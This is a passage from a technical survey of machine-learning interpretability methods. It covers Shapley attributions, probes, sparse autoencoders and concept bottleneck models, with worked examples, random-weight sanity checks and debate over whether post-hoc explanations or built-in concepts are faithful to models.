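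Some methods avoid this by filling in missing inputs with values that fit the ones they keep, but they can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁ and ignores x₂, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The prediction for (1, 1) is 3, which is 1.5 above the average output. Because knowing x₂ also reveals x₁, the two inputs split this difference equally and get 0.75 each, even though changing x₂ would have no effect on the model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes this as a trade-off, in which methods that use unrealistic mixtures respect the model but not the data. It shows that methods that use realistic values can be deliberately manipulated too, even when the calculation is accurate.

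Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that heatmaps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. One likely reason is that a heatmap picks up outlines from the image itself, whatever the network does with them. Dombrowski and colleagues altered heatmaps by making small changes to an image that left the prediction the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites both results as evidence that attribution is fragile.

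The randomisation result shows that a heatmap highlighting a sensible region is weak evidence. It does not show that Shapley values are wrong, since they describe whatever function they are applied to, even a random one. A common alternative is to delete the highest-scoring inputs and check whether the prediction changes more than it does when others are deleted. This tests the explanation against the model, but it again relies on inputs with missing parts, so a large change may only mean that the model was never trained on images with holes in them.

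### Probes

To build a probe, researchers run many labelled inputs through a model, record the representation h for each, and train a small classifier to predict the label from h. The usual choice is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, w and b are fitted to the labels, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's accuracy on new inputs estimates how easily a linear function can recover the concept.

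*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists much broader conclusions that researchers have drawn from high accuracy, including that the representation is good and that the probe reveals how the model does its task. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the representation may contain information that the probe cannot extract. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary network, the probes recovered the concepts less accurately than a concept bottleneck did. This supports building concepts in when they need to be easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the ordinary network lacked the concepts or stored them nonlinearly.

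A probe can detect a concept that the model never uses. Suppose a representation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The model's diagnosis is 2h₁, and h₂ is 1 when the X-ray shows an enlarged heart and 0 otherwise. A probe with w = (0, 1) detects "enlarged heart" perfectly, but changing h₂ from 1 to 0 doesn't affect the diagnosis, which depends only on h₁.

Unused information like this is common because training does little to remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as possibly left over from earlier processing. The network may not even represent the concept separately. For example, if enlarged hearts usually occur with fluid around the lungs, a probe for one can score well by detecting the other.

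In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used control datasets to show that a probe can recover linguistic properties the model doesn't need for its judgment. Some of these properties come from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the model's input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how much of a probe's success remains when the network's weights are random. In three experiments, it compares probes trained on a normal model with probes trained on 100 copies with random weights, and counts the copies on which the probe does at least as well. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 101, so it can't be lower than about 0.01.

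One experiment probed BERT, a language model from Google, for whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing. In the last experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

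Random networks do well on these tests because they scramble information without destroying much of it. A review containing "awful" still produces a different representation from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. The experiments therefore show that comparing a probe with guessing overstates what training added, because some of the information was already in the words. What training added is measured by how much better a probe does on the trained network than on the random one. The experiments do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

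Even a large lead over random networks doesn't show that the model uses the concept. To test that, a researcher has to change the concept inside the model and see whether the output changes. The problem of editing a black box through a probe is covered later. A null result can also mislead here. In an example from the same paper, units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When X is 1, switching off either unit alone has no effect because the other still carries the signal, so a researcher who tried each in turn could conclude that neither matters. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does change the output, so what a researcher learns depends on which interventions they try.

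### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labeled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features without labels and rewrites each representation as a combination of a few of them.

The reason for using one is a hypothesis called superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than its representation has numbers by assigning the features to overlapping directions. One number may then vary with several unrelated features, so no single name fits it. But if only a few features are active on any one input, a method that looks for sparse combinations may be able to separate them.

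In a standard version, the autoencoder turns a representation x into feature activations z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature activations. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a feature would need an activation of 2. Using that feature lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Many newer versions, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

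This objective doesn't reward features for being ones that people can name or that the original model uses, so researchers test for both afterwards. To name a feature, they usually show a language model the passages that activate it most and ask for a description. A language model then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and how well it predicts this is the feature's automated interpretability score.

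Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this score on open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell almost to chance when the team replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise each time a word appeared, so the score can still detect a lack of structure.

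The likely explanation is that the score partly reflects patterns in text. A random network still gives a rare word a distinctive representation, so a feature can respond to that word and a language model can label it correctly, even though the label describes nothing the network learned. But Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth.

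Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which controls when each feature is active. In another, they fixed the encoder and trained the directions. A third "soft-frozen" version allowed the directions to move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the headline scores:

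| Test | Partly frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Sparse probing measures how well one or a few features identify a known concept. Causal editing tests whether changing features alters one fact the model gives about something, such as a city's country, without altering other facts.

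Partly random dictionaries can score this well because they are so large. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will point roughly the right way by chance, and the parts that are still trained can use them. So high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

The near-ties do not show that learned directions are worthless. Causal editing scores reached only 0.57 to 0.62 when the directions were fixed completely at random. The version that matched or beat full training was the soft-frozen one, whose directions are not really random. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target originally at right angles to it (a perfect match would be 1).

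Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they had chosen, so they could check the dictionaries against those features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them. A weak benchmark can't explain this result, though real representations may be easier or harder than the artificial ones.

### Replies, repairs and stricter tests

Common benchmarks are part of the problem because they do not measure the quality of sparse autoencoders well. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited several using *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic dataset with 16,384 known features. Across 35 trained autoencoders, the average cosine between learned directions and their matching true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Yet almost all of them scored above 0.99 on a probing task that allowed 16 features, so the task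 barely distinguished good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Another benchmark, which tests removal of a misleading correlation, ranked an artificially perfect dictionary below those of 11 of the 35 autoencoders.

Some benchmarks do distinguish trained autoencoders from frozen ones. Shi and colleagues report that the probing gap widens to between 3.0% and 7.9% when the probe can use five features. They also describe a test on circuits, the groups of features that together produce a behaviour, in which trained and frozen autoencoders give different results.

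A test for false alarms separates sparse autoencoder features from individual neurons and random directions much more sharply. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to examine predictions about clinical trials, checked whether features were active on passages written to match a different feature's name. Sparse autoencoder features were active on 2% to 4% of these passages, compared with 36% to 66% for individual neurons and random directions. Checking only the passages that match a feature's name hides this difference, because a direction that is active on nearly everything will be active on those passages too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing descriptions on hard negatives, meaning text that resembles the concept without containing it.

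Learned dictionaries also help with some practical tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes a system that uses feature activations to find corresponding items in different collections, for example in formal mathematics. The paper committed in advance to keeping its claim about sparse autoencoders only if the trained dictionary significantly beat a random one of the same size and sparsity on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The trained dictionary won 16 of the 17 comparisons eventually run and tied the other.

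In other cases, the control showed that a trained dictionary of features was unnecessary. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a language model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training on example answers. The result was about 16 standard deviations from chance, and it stayed there when a random dictionary replaced the trained one, so the detection was real but was not evidence about the autoencoder's features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) presents a dictionary built, without further training, from the weights a language model uses to choose its next word. It kept 92% to 100% of a trained autoencoder's above-chance accuracy on sparse probing. That dictionary is not random, since the model learned those weights, so the result mainly casts doubt on whether training a separate autoencoder is worth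 the effort.

Another way to check whether features belong to the model is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. In earlier work on one of Meta's Llama models, Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features recurred. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in several models, the features whose removal most worsened the model's predictions were less likely to recur than others. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 such features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

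Delisle and Tan traced this to a few extremely large values in the representation, which put most of its variance along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each run learns a different one. Removing one feature then upsets the balance among the others, so the feature looks important. The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. One autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

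The fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding a penalty on activity, as in the objective above, also raised the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Across the whole dictionary, though, only 44% to 68% of features recurred even after the fix. The most important features therefore become far more trustworthy, but the full dictionary is still not a unique description of the model.

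In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained sparse autoencoders from different random starts on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired up their features. Two features can point the same way and still be active on different inputs, so Li compared how removing each one changed the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature. Depending on the encoder and settings, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second autoencoder had random directions.

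This is a more demanding control than the benchmark scores because it tests causal effects and requires the results of two independent runs to agree. The wide range also means that researchers should check each feature before relying on it, and they have to choose carefully where to measure. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the word where it is most active, which depends on the autoencoder. In one comparison, two versions of the same feature were most active at the same word only 13.9% of the time. Measuring all versions at the same words removed almost all of the apparent difference between autoencoders in a feature's effect.

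Scoring automated descriptions of features does not test whether the features recur between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high interpretability scores for features of a GPT-2 with random weights, even though those features did not recur. It also finds that unstable features in trained models tend to span the same region of the representation each time. An autoencoder may therefore find the same region on each run but divide it into different features. If so, the individual features it names depend partly on the run, even though the region they span is a property of the model.

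### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

Probes and sparse autoencoders don't change the original model's prediction. A post-hoc concept bottleneck replaces the model's final step so that the prediction is computed from named concepts. The lung-nodule system described earlier works this way.

In the original method, from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the encoder stays frozen. For each concept, researchers collect examples with and without it and use their representations to find a direction cᵢ, called a concept activation vector. The examples don't have to come from the data used to train the encoder, which saves labelling. If the concept has no labelled examples, a vision-language model can supply a direction from the concept's name. The score for each concept is the projection of the representation h onto its direction, and a simple classifier g predicts the answer from the m scores:

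sᵢ = (cᵢ · h) / ‖cᵢ‖²  and  ŷ = g(s₁, …, s_m).

The classifier is usually a sparse linear model or a small decision tree. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) changes the order of the steps, first extracting directions from the representation and then using a multimodal language model to name them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant with a side channel that preserves accuracy by giving the classifier the full representation h as well as the scores.

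*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser et al., 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, random directions can be competitive with real concept directions. High accuracy, even without a side channel, therefore does not necessarily show that the concepts capture what the task needs.

For example, suppose h has two numbers, and someone labels two arbitrary directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". Ignoring scaling, the scores are a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂, so a classifier can recover h₁ as (a + b)/2 and h₂ as (a − b)/2. If the best classifier on the original representation is 4h₁ + 2h₂, then 3a + b gives exactly the same predictions. The resulting explanation would attribute three units of the classifier's output to each unit of "bone spur", even though that direction is unrelated to bone spurs.

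The same thing happens in larger models. If there are at least as many independent directions as numbers in the representation, a linear classifier can recover everything. With fewer, some information is lost, but often not much. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, enough random projections nearly preserve the distances between all pairs in a finite set of points, and the number of projections needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Inputs far apart in the original representation stay far apart in the scores, so a classifier can still distinguish them.

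The number of concepts therefore matters. A system with hundreds of concepts can pass on most of the representation whatever the concepts are called, while the lung-nodule system, with only eight attributes and the nodule's size, can pass on much less. A classifier that can use only a few concepts per answer is also less able to reconstruct the representation. In either case, accuracy is evidence about the concepts only if it is higher than with the same number of random directions.

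Even a direction that does better than random may not represent the concept it is named after, and Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two sources of error. One is a shift between the data used to learn the concept and the data used for the task. Suppose researchers learn "striped" from close-up photographs of fabric and then apply it to photographs of wild animals. In the fabric photographs, the direction that best separates striped from plain may also reflect lighting or sharp focus. Those cues can mean something else, or nothing, in the animal photographs. Borrowing examples from another dataset makes the method less work to apply, but it also introduces this risk.

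The other source is systematic error in generated labels. When a vision-language model labels the images instead of people, some mistakes are random, and these do surprisingly little harm. One common way to find a concept direction is to subtract the average representation of the negative examples, μ₋, from that of the positive ones, μ₊. Suppose 20% of the images labelled "striped" are actually plain, 10% of those labelled "plain" are actually striped, and the mistakes are otherwise random. The calculated direction is then

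(0.8μ₊ + 0.2μ₋) − (0.1μ₊ + 0.9μ₋) = 0.7(μ₊ − μ₋).

It is shorter than the true difference but points the same way.

Systematic labelling mistakes shift the concept's direction. If the plain animals labelled "striped" are mostly standing in tall grass, the average for "striped" moves towards grass, and the concept moves with it. Collecting more images with the same labeller doesn't help, because these mistakes don't cancel out. Testing the concept on more of that labeller's output wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the test labels would contain the same mistakes. The concept scores need checking against human labels on images from the task itself.

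## Does building concepts in guarantee a faithful explanation?

Post-hoc methods sometimes produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing, and some researchers conclude that explaining a model after training is the wrong approach. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that people who make decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should use models that are interpretable from the start.

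### Rudin's argument

Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it matched everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box. So if the black box is still needed, its explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user usually can't tell which cases those are.

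An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A simpler model that uses race could make nearly the same predictions, but it would wrongly suggest that the original uses race. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the race term may have reflected effects of age and criminal history that the linear model could not capture.

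Rudin's argument works against explanations meant to replace the whole model, but many explanations are much narrower. "Lowering this variable by one unit lowers this score by 0.4" can be exactly true of a network with a million weights. Built-in explanations are partial too. A concept bottleneck's list of contributions leaves out everything the encoder does between the pixels and the concepts. Rudin's argument therefore shows that matching a model's predictions is a poor test of whether an explanation describes the model's computation, but not that every statement about a black box is unreliable.

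### Does ordinary training create anything to find?

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, think the problem starts in training, before anyone chooses an explanation method. Standard training rewards only good predictions. It does not require the representation to divide into meaningful units, or the model to behave sensibly when part of the input is missing. Post-hoc methods look for such structures, but Madsen and colleagues say "they were never created".

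Training could still produce structure that nobody intended, if it helps prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They acknowledge that the success of this research depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove something similar for an idealised case. They assume that hidden variables, called latents, generate each input, and that the label probabilities depend on weighted sums of those latents. Let n′ be the number of independent sums that matter for the labels, and m the number of units in the representation. If m is at least n′, every encoder that minimises the usual classification loss has the form

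h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where z is the list of latents, A is a fixed matrix and ν(z) has no effect on the prediction. In other words, the best encoder undoes whatever complicated process turned the latents into pixels, at least for the part that matters to the labels. With fewer than n′ units, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, the change appeared at eight units, as the theory predicts.

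The matrix A can still mix the latents. If one unit holds size + brightness and another holds size + 2 × brightness, neither can be named after a single concept, although subtracting the first from the second recovers brightness. Zhou and Klindt show that further constraints can separate the latents. When there are exactly as many units as latents, requiring activations to be non-negative and favouring small ones can give each latent its own unit. A sparse dictionary can also recover the latents if only a few are active at a time and the mixing keeps them distinguishable.

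"Never created" is therefore too strong as a general claim. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best possible encoder, and it doesn't guarantee that the latents match anything people have a word for. Current tools can also miss structure that exists, as sparse autoencoders did in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Zhou and Klindt's encoders learn from class labels. Methods that use no labels face a more basic obstacle. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied unsupervised methods that try to give each underlying factor in the data its own part of the representation. They proved that any set of independent factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on all the old ones but leave the data looking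 exactly the same.

For example, suppose a dataset contains pictures of discs whose size s and brightness b vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define

p = (s + b)/√2  and  q = (s − b)/√2.

Like s and b, these mixtures are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. p and q can describe any picture that s and b can. The pictures alone therefore give an algorithm no basis for selecting size and brightness over the mixtures.

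Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors.

The theorem shows that some assumption about the model and the data is necessary, and concept labels are one option among several. Supporters of built-in concepts can cite it to argue for human labels, since labelling discs as large or small would rule out p as a measure of size. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) instead uses causal minimality, roughly a preference for the simplest causal account of the data. It arranges concepts in a hierarchy and gives conditions under which each recovered variable corresponds to one true variable rather than a mixture. Real data may meet those conditions only approximately,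 although related theory gives some hope that this is enough. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) relies on differences between classes. If the classes are diverse enough, the concepts that distinguish them can be separated without concept labels.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example of how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a measurement is high half the time and low half the time. There are at least two ways to explain this:

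| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | A (75% of cases), B (25%) | C (50%), D (50%) |
| How they produce the measurement | A gives "high" two-thirds of the time and "low" otherwise; B always gives "low" | C always gives "high"; D always gives "low" |
| Conclusion from a "low" reading | A and B are equally likely | D is certain |

Both accounts fit the data perfectly, so a researcher cannot choose between them by collecting more of the same data. The researcher has to rule out some accounts in advance, for example by assuming that each concept always produces the same measurement.

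The identifiability argument therefore supports structural assumptions in general, not human concepts in particular. Human labels have the advantage of coming with names, whereas minimality might isolate a single true variable without showing what it represents. But labels don't completely remove the ambiguity about what a variable represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without cases where one changes and the other doesn't. The same problem affects training, because an encoder, like a probe, can match its labels by detecting something that always accompanies the concept.

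### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Different models can predict equally well for different reasons. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. People now often use it to criticise post-hoc explanations, but according to *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), Breiman originally used it to warn against drawing conclusions from simple models that fit the data well.

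The disagreements can be large. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. In one case, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across models with nearly identical accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in random details of training, such as starting weights or data order. They then counted the top-scoring features shared by pairs of similarly accurate networks that made the same prediction for the same input. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions do not prove that the networks work differently. Attribution methods can also give different results for a single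 network.

Madsen and colleagues try to limit this problem by fixing the concept list and the formula for contributions before training, so that every version of a model is explained in the same terms. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but the versions can still differ in the reasons behind their predictions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained sets of concept bottleneck models to recognise animals. They kept only models that came within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model in recognising both the animals and the concepts.

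Five of these models recognised beavers in different ways. One relied mostly on the absence of features such as stripes, flight and a desert habitat. Another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size, and a third used "jungle", which has little to do with beavers. Feng and colleagues had trained these models to differ, but ordinary retraining also produced variety. Each model's ten most important concepts, taken together, included 43 different concepts for the ordinarily retrained models and 59 for the models trained to differ.

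Each beaver explanation could be perfectly faithful to its own model, so disagreement between models is not evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. That disagreement is a problem for anyone who treats a model's explanation as a fact about beavers or a disease.

Disagreement about a single model is more worrying for post-hoc methods. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks and found many explanations of the same network that passed strict causal tests but disagreed about which parts produced its behaviour and what algorithm those parts carried out. A concept layer that adds up contributions avoids part of this problem because its formula determines how much each concept variable adds to the output. The encoder underneath remains just as open to competing explanations.

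Rudin also uses the Rashomon effect to argue for built-in models. If many models fit the data well, at least one is probably interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model need not reduce accuracy. Rudin cites the example of a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that equally accurate models can also differ in fairness, so people can choose a fairer one.

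This reasoning makes a good interpretable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. It is most convincing when the inputs already mean something to people, as age and past arrests do, and less so when they are pixels. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models were less accurate than standard models at identifying bird species, though not at grading knee X-rays.

### Five conditions and a worked example

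Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions for a model to count as inherently interpretable.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variable is part of the computation that produces the output | A probe finds "enlarged heart" in numbers that the diagnosis ignores |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance | An explanation predicts a drop of 1.5, but the score drops by 2 |
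| Validity | Training covered the kind of change being tested | Someone blacks out pixels, but training included no images with holes |
| Interpretation | The description accurately says what the variable encodes | A "sports" variable also encodes gender |
| Coverage | Named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest | Unnamed information does most of the work |

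Nativeness, agreement and validity together make an explanation causally faithful. Interpretation and coverage make it semantically faithful.

Suppose a language model is scoring "goal" as a possible next word. Its "sports" concept contributes 1.2, its "cooking" concept contributes −0.3, and a residual of 0.6 comes from information that no named concept covers. The score is

1.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.5.

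If someone sets the sports contribution to zero, the score becomes −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3. It drops by exactly 1.2, as the explanation predicts. The explanation has no approximation error because it uses the same sum that the model uses to calculate the score.

Now suppose the "sports" variable also rises when a passage mentions men, so that perhaps 0.8 of its contribution comes from sport and 0.4 from gender. Removing the variable still gives exactly 0.3, and would do so even if the variable were renamed "weather", because the calculation doesn't use the name. The arithmetic therefore can't reveal a wrong label. The architecture guarantees that the variable's stated contribution matches the effect of removing it, which is part of causal faithfulness, but semantic faithfulness needs separate evidence about what makes the variable rise and fall.

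The exact answer is also narrow, because it gives only the score when someone switches off the sports variable. A similar passage that isn't about sport may score differently, since the residual might also contain traces of sport. If the residual fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in the new passage and the cooking contribution stayed the same, the score would be −0.1 instead of 0.3.

Coverage depends on whether positive and negative contributions are allowed to cancel. If they are, the two concepts contribute a net 0.9 out of 1.5, or 60%. If we instead add up the sizes of the contributions regardless of sign, the two concepts account for 1.5 out of 2.1, or 71%. With a threshold of two-thirds coverage, the model would fail by the first method and pass by the second.

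A simple sum of concept contributions guarantees nativeness and agreement, but validity depends on training. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, on text with some words masked, so inputs with words removed are similar to those it was trained on. When they change a concept variable, they use only values that occurred during training. Interpretation and coverage need further training penalties, and someone has to check the results. Madsen and colleagues claim only to answer specific questions about the network, not to explain every part of it.

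Some built-in models aren't even causally faithful. XpertXAI could show a doctor findings that its decision tree had not used. But a post-hoc concept bottleneck can pass the agreement test perfectly if its final classifier is a simple sum, even though its encoder was trained without concepts. This part of the guarantee therefore comes from how the model calculates its prediction, and doesn't require concepts from the start of training. If including them from the start has an advantage, it must be something else, such as more accurate labels or a smaller residual.

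### Explanations that help without matching

Defenders of post-hoc methods often accept that the explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. Hatherley and colleagues describe possible benefits in medicine. Explanations can give doctors a better practical understanding of how a system behaves, make doctors working with AI more accurate, and help them justify their decisions.

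The point about justification is convincing when doctors can check the reason themselves. If a heatmap draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow that turns out to be a nodule, the nodule can justify a biopsy whatever the network computed. The point is less convincing when the explanation concerns a complicated combination of blood tests that no doctor could assess alone. Practical understanding also requires an explanation to be somewhat faithful. A doctor who wrongly believes that a system gives great weight to age will make poor guesses about what it will do with older patients. A later section covers experiments with doctors that test whether explanations improve accuracy.

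*Data over dialogue* (2025) objects that a post-hoc explanation adds uncertainty, because users have to judge the explanation method as well as the model. Concept bottlenecks don't entirely avoid this problem, since their users have to judge whether the concept labels are accurate.

Finding hidden faults is a different task from justifying a decision, and it depends heavily on knowing what the network actually used. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin says that post-hoc explanations of a black box would have been enough to reveal this problem. A concept bottleneck could make it harder to notice. If its encoder used the word "portable" to raise the score for "enlarged heart", the doctor would see only a reasonable medical term. A heatmap for that concept score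 might reveal the mistake.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that common post-hoc methods help scientists check whether a system's classifications are morally and socially acceptable. It is responding to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who had argued that post-hoc analysis gives them no way to do this. These methods can suggest what to investigate, but the COMPAS dispute shows why even a reassuring explanation needs a direct test. To find out whether a model uses race as an input, an investigator can change race while keeping everything else the same.

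Another defence, which Hatherley and colleagues also use, is a comparison with human experts. *Position* applies this comparison to science, noting that experts can perform reliably even though they construct their reasons afterwards.

The comparison supports trusting a system for its good record rather than for its explanations. A biased expert can also give respectable reasons, so hospitals check outcomes and ask for second opinions. An AI system's record may not carry over to a new hospital with different patients or scanners, and a plausible explanation may not show that anything has changed. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts a version of this limit and argues that researchers can learn from a model without understanding its whole mechanism if they treat explanations as approximate and test them rigorously. By that standard, many of the methods that failed the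 random-weight controls would need better evidence before anyone relied on them.

### Can known concepts lead to new discoveries?

An encoder restricted to known concepts seems badly suited to scientists who want to learn something new from a model. Rudin replies that if a pattern is useful enough for a black box to exploit, a transparent model might find it too, as long as its designers make it flexible enough.

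This reply is plausible when the discovery is a new relationship between familiar things, as with P-NET's finding about MDM4, a gene already in its database. It is weaker when the discovery involves a property that nobody has named. A knee model with ten concepts can learn new ways to combine them, but it has no unit for an eleventh, so information about that concept will either be lost or end up in a unit named for a different one.

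*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and the difference appears only when someone brings a magnet near them. Similarly, different methods of examining a representation can reveal different structures, some of which may need new words. People risk seeing familiar ideas in unfamiliar patterns, as researchers have done when naming arbitrary groups of words produced by topic models.

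Training an encoder without built-in concepts can therefore lead to discoveries, but it doesn't make them trustworthy. Scientists need to check whether a new feature appears again when the model is retrained, and then look for independent evidence in new observations or experiments.

Rudin's argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions, and it allows for black boxes during research, for instance to find out how accurate a model can be. Researchers could also compare a black box with a concept model to look for missing concepts. Suppose the black box gets 90% of cases right and the concept model gets 84%. The concept list may be incomplete, but the encoder may also be recognising the concepts badly, or the final predictor may be too simple. To narrow this down, researchers could give a more flexible predictor the true concept values. If that predictor reaches 90%, the list probably contains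 enough information. If it doesn't, the cases that only the black box gets right are a good place to look for a new concept.

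## Do built-in concepts carry only the meaning on their label?

A concept model can sometimes perform as well as a black box even when its list of concepts is incomplete, because the missing information still reaches the predictor through leakage. Leakage is the main reason to doubt that a built-in concept matches its label.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must tell crows from ravens. Half the images show crows, half show ravens, and every bird has black wings. The "black wings" variable runs from 0 to 1, and the encoder outputs 0.6 for every crow and 0.9 for every raven. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the encoder detects black wings correctly in every image. But the predictor can identify the species every time by checking whether the score is above 0.75.

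Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells us about another:

I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and H(y | c) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows c. With two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for both species, so it leaves the whole bit of uncertainty and carries 0 bits about the answer. The encoder's variable leaves no uncertainty and carries 1 bit. Everything that the predictor uses here is leakage.

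Suppose a birdwatcher sees that the wings are black and sets the variable to 1. That value is correct for every image, but it erases the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, so the predictor classifies every bird as a raven and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

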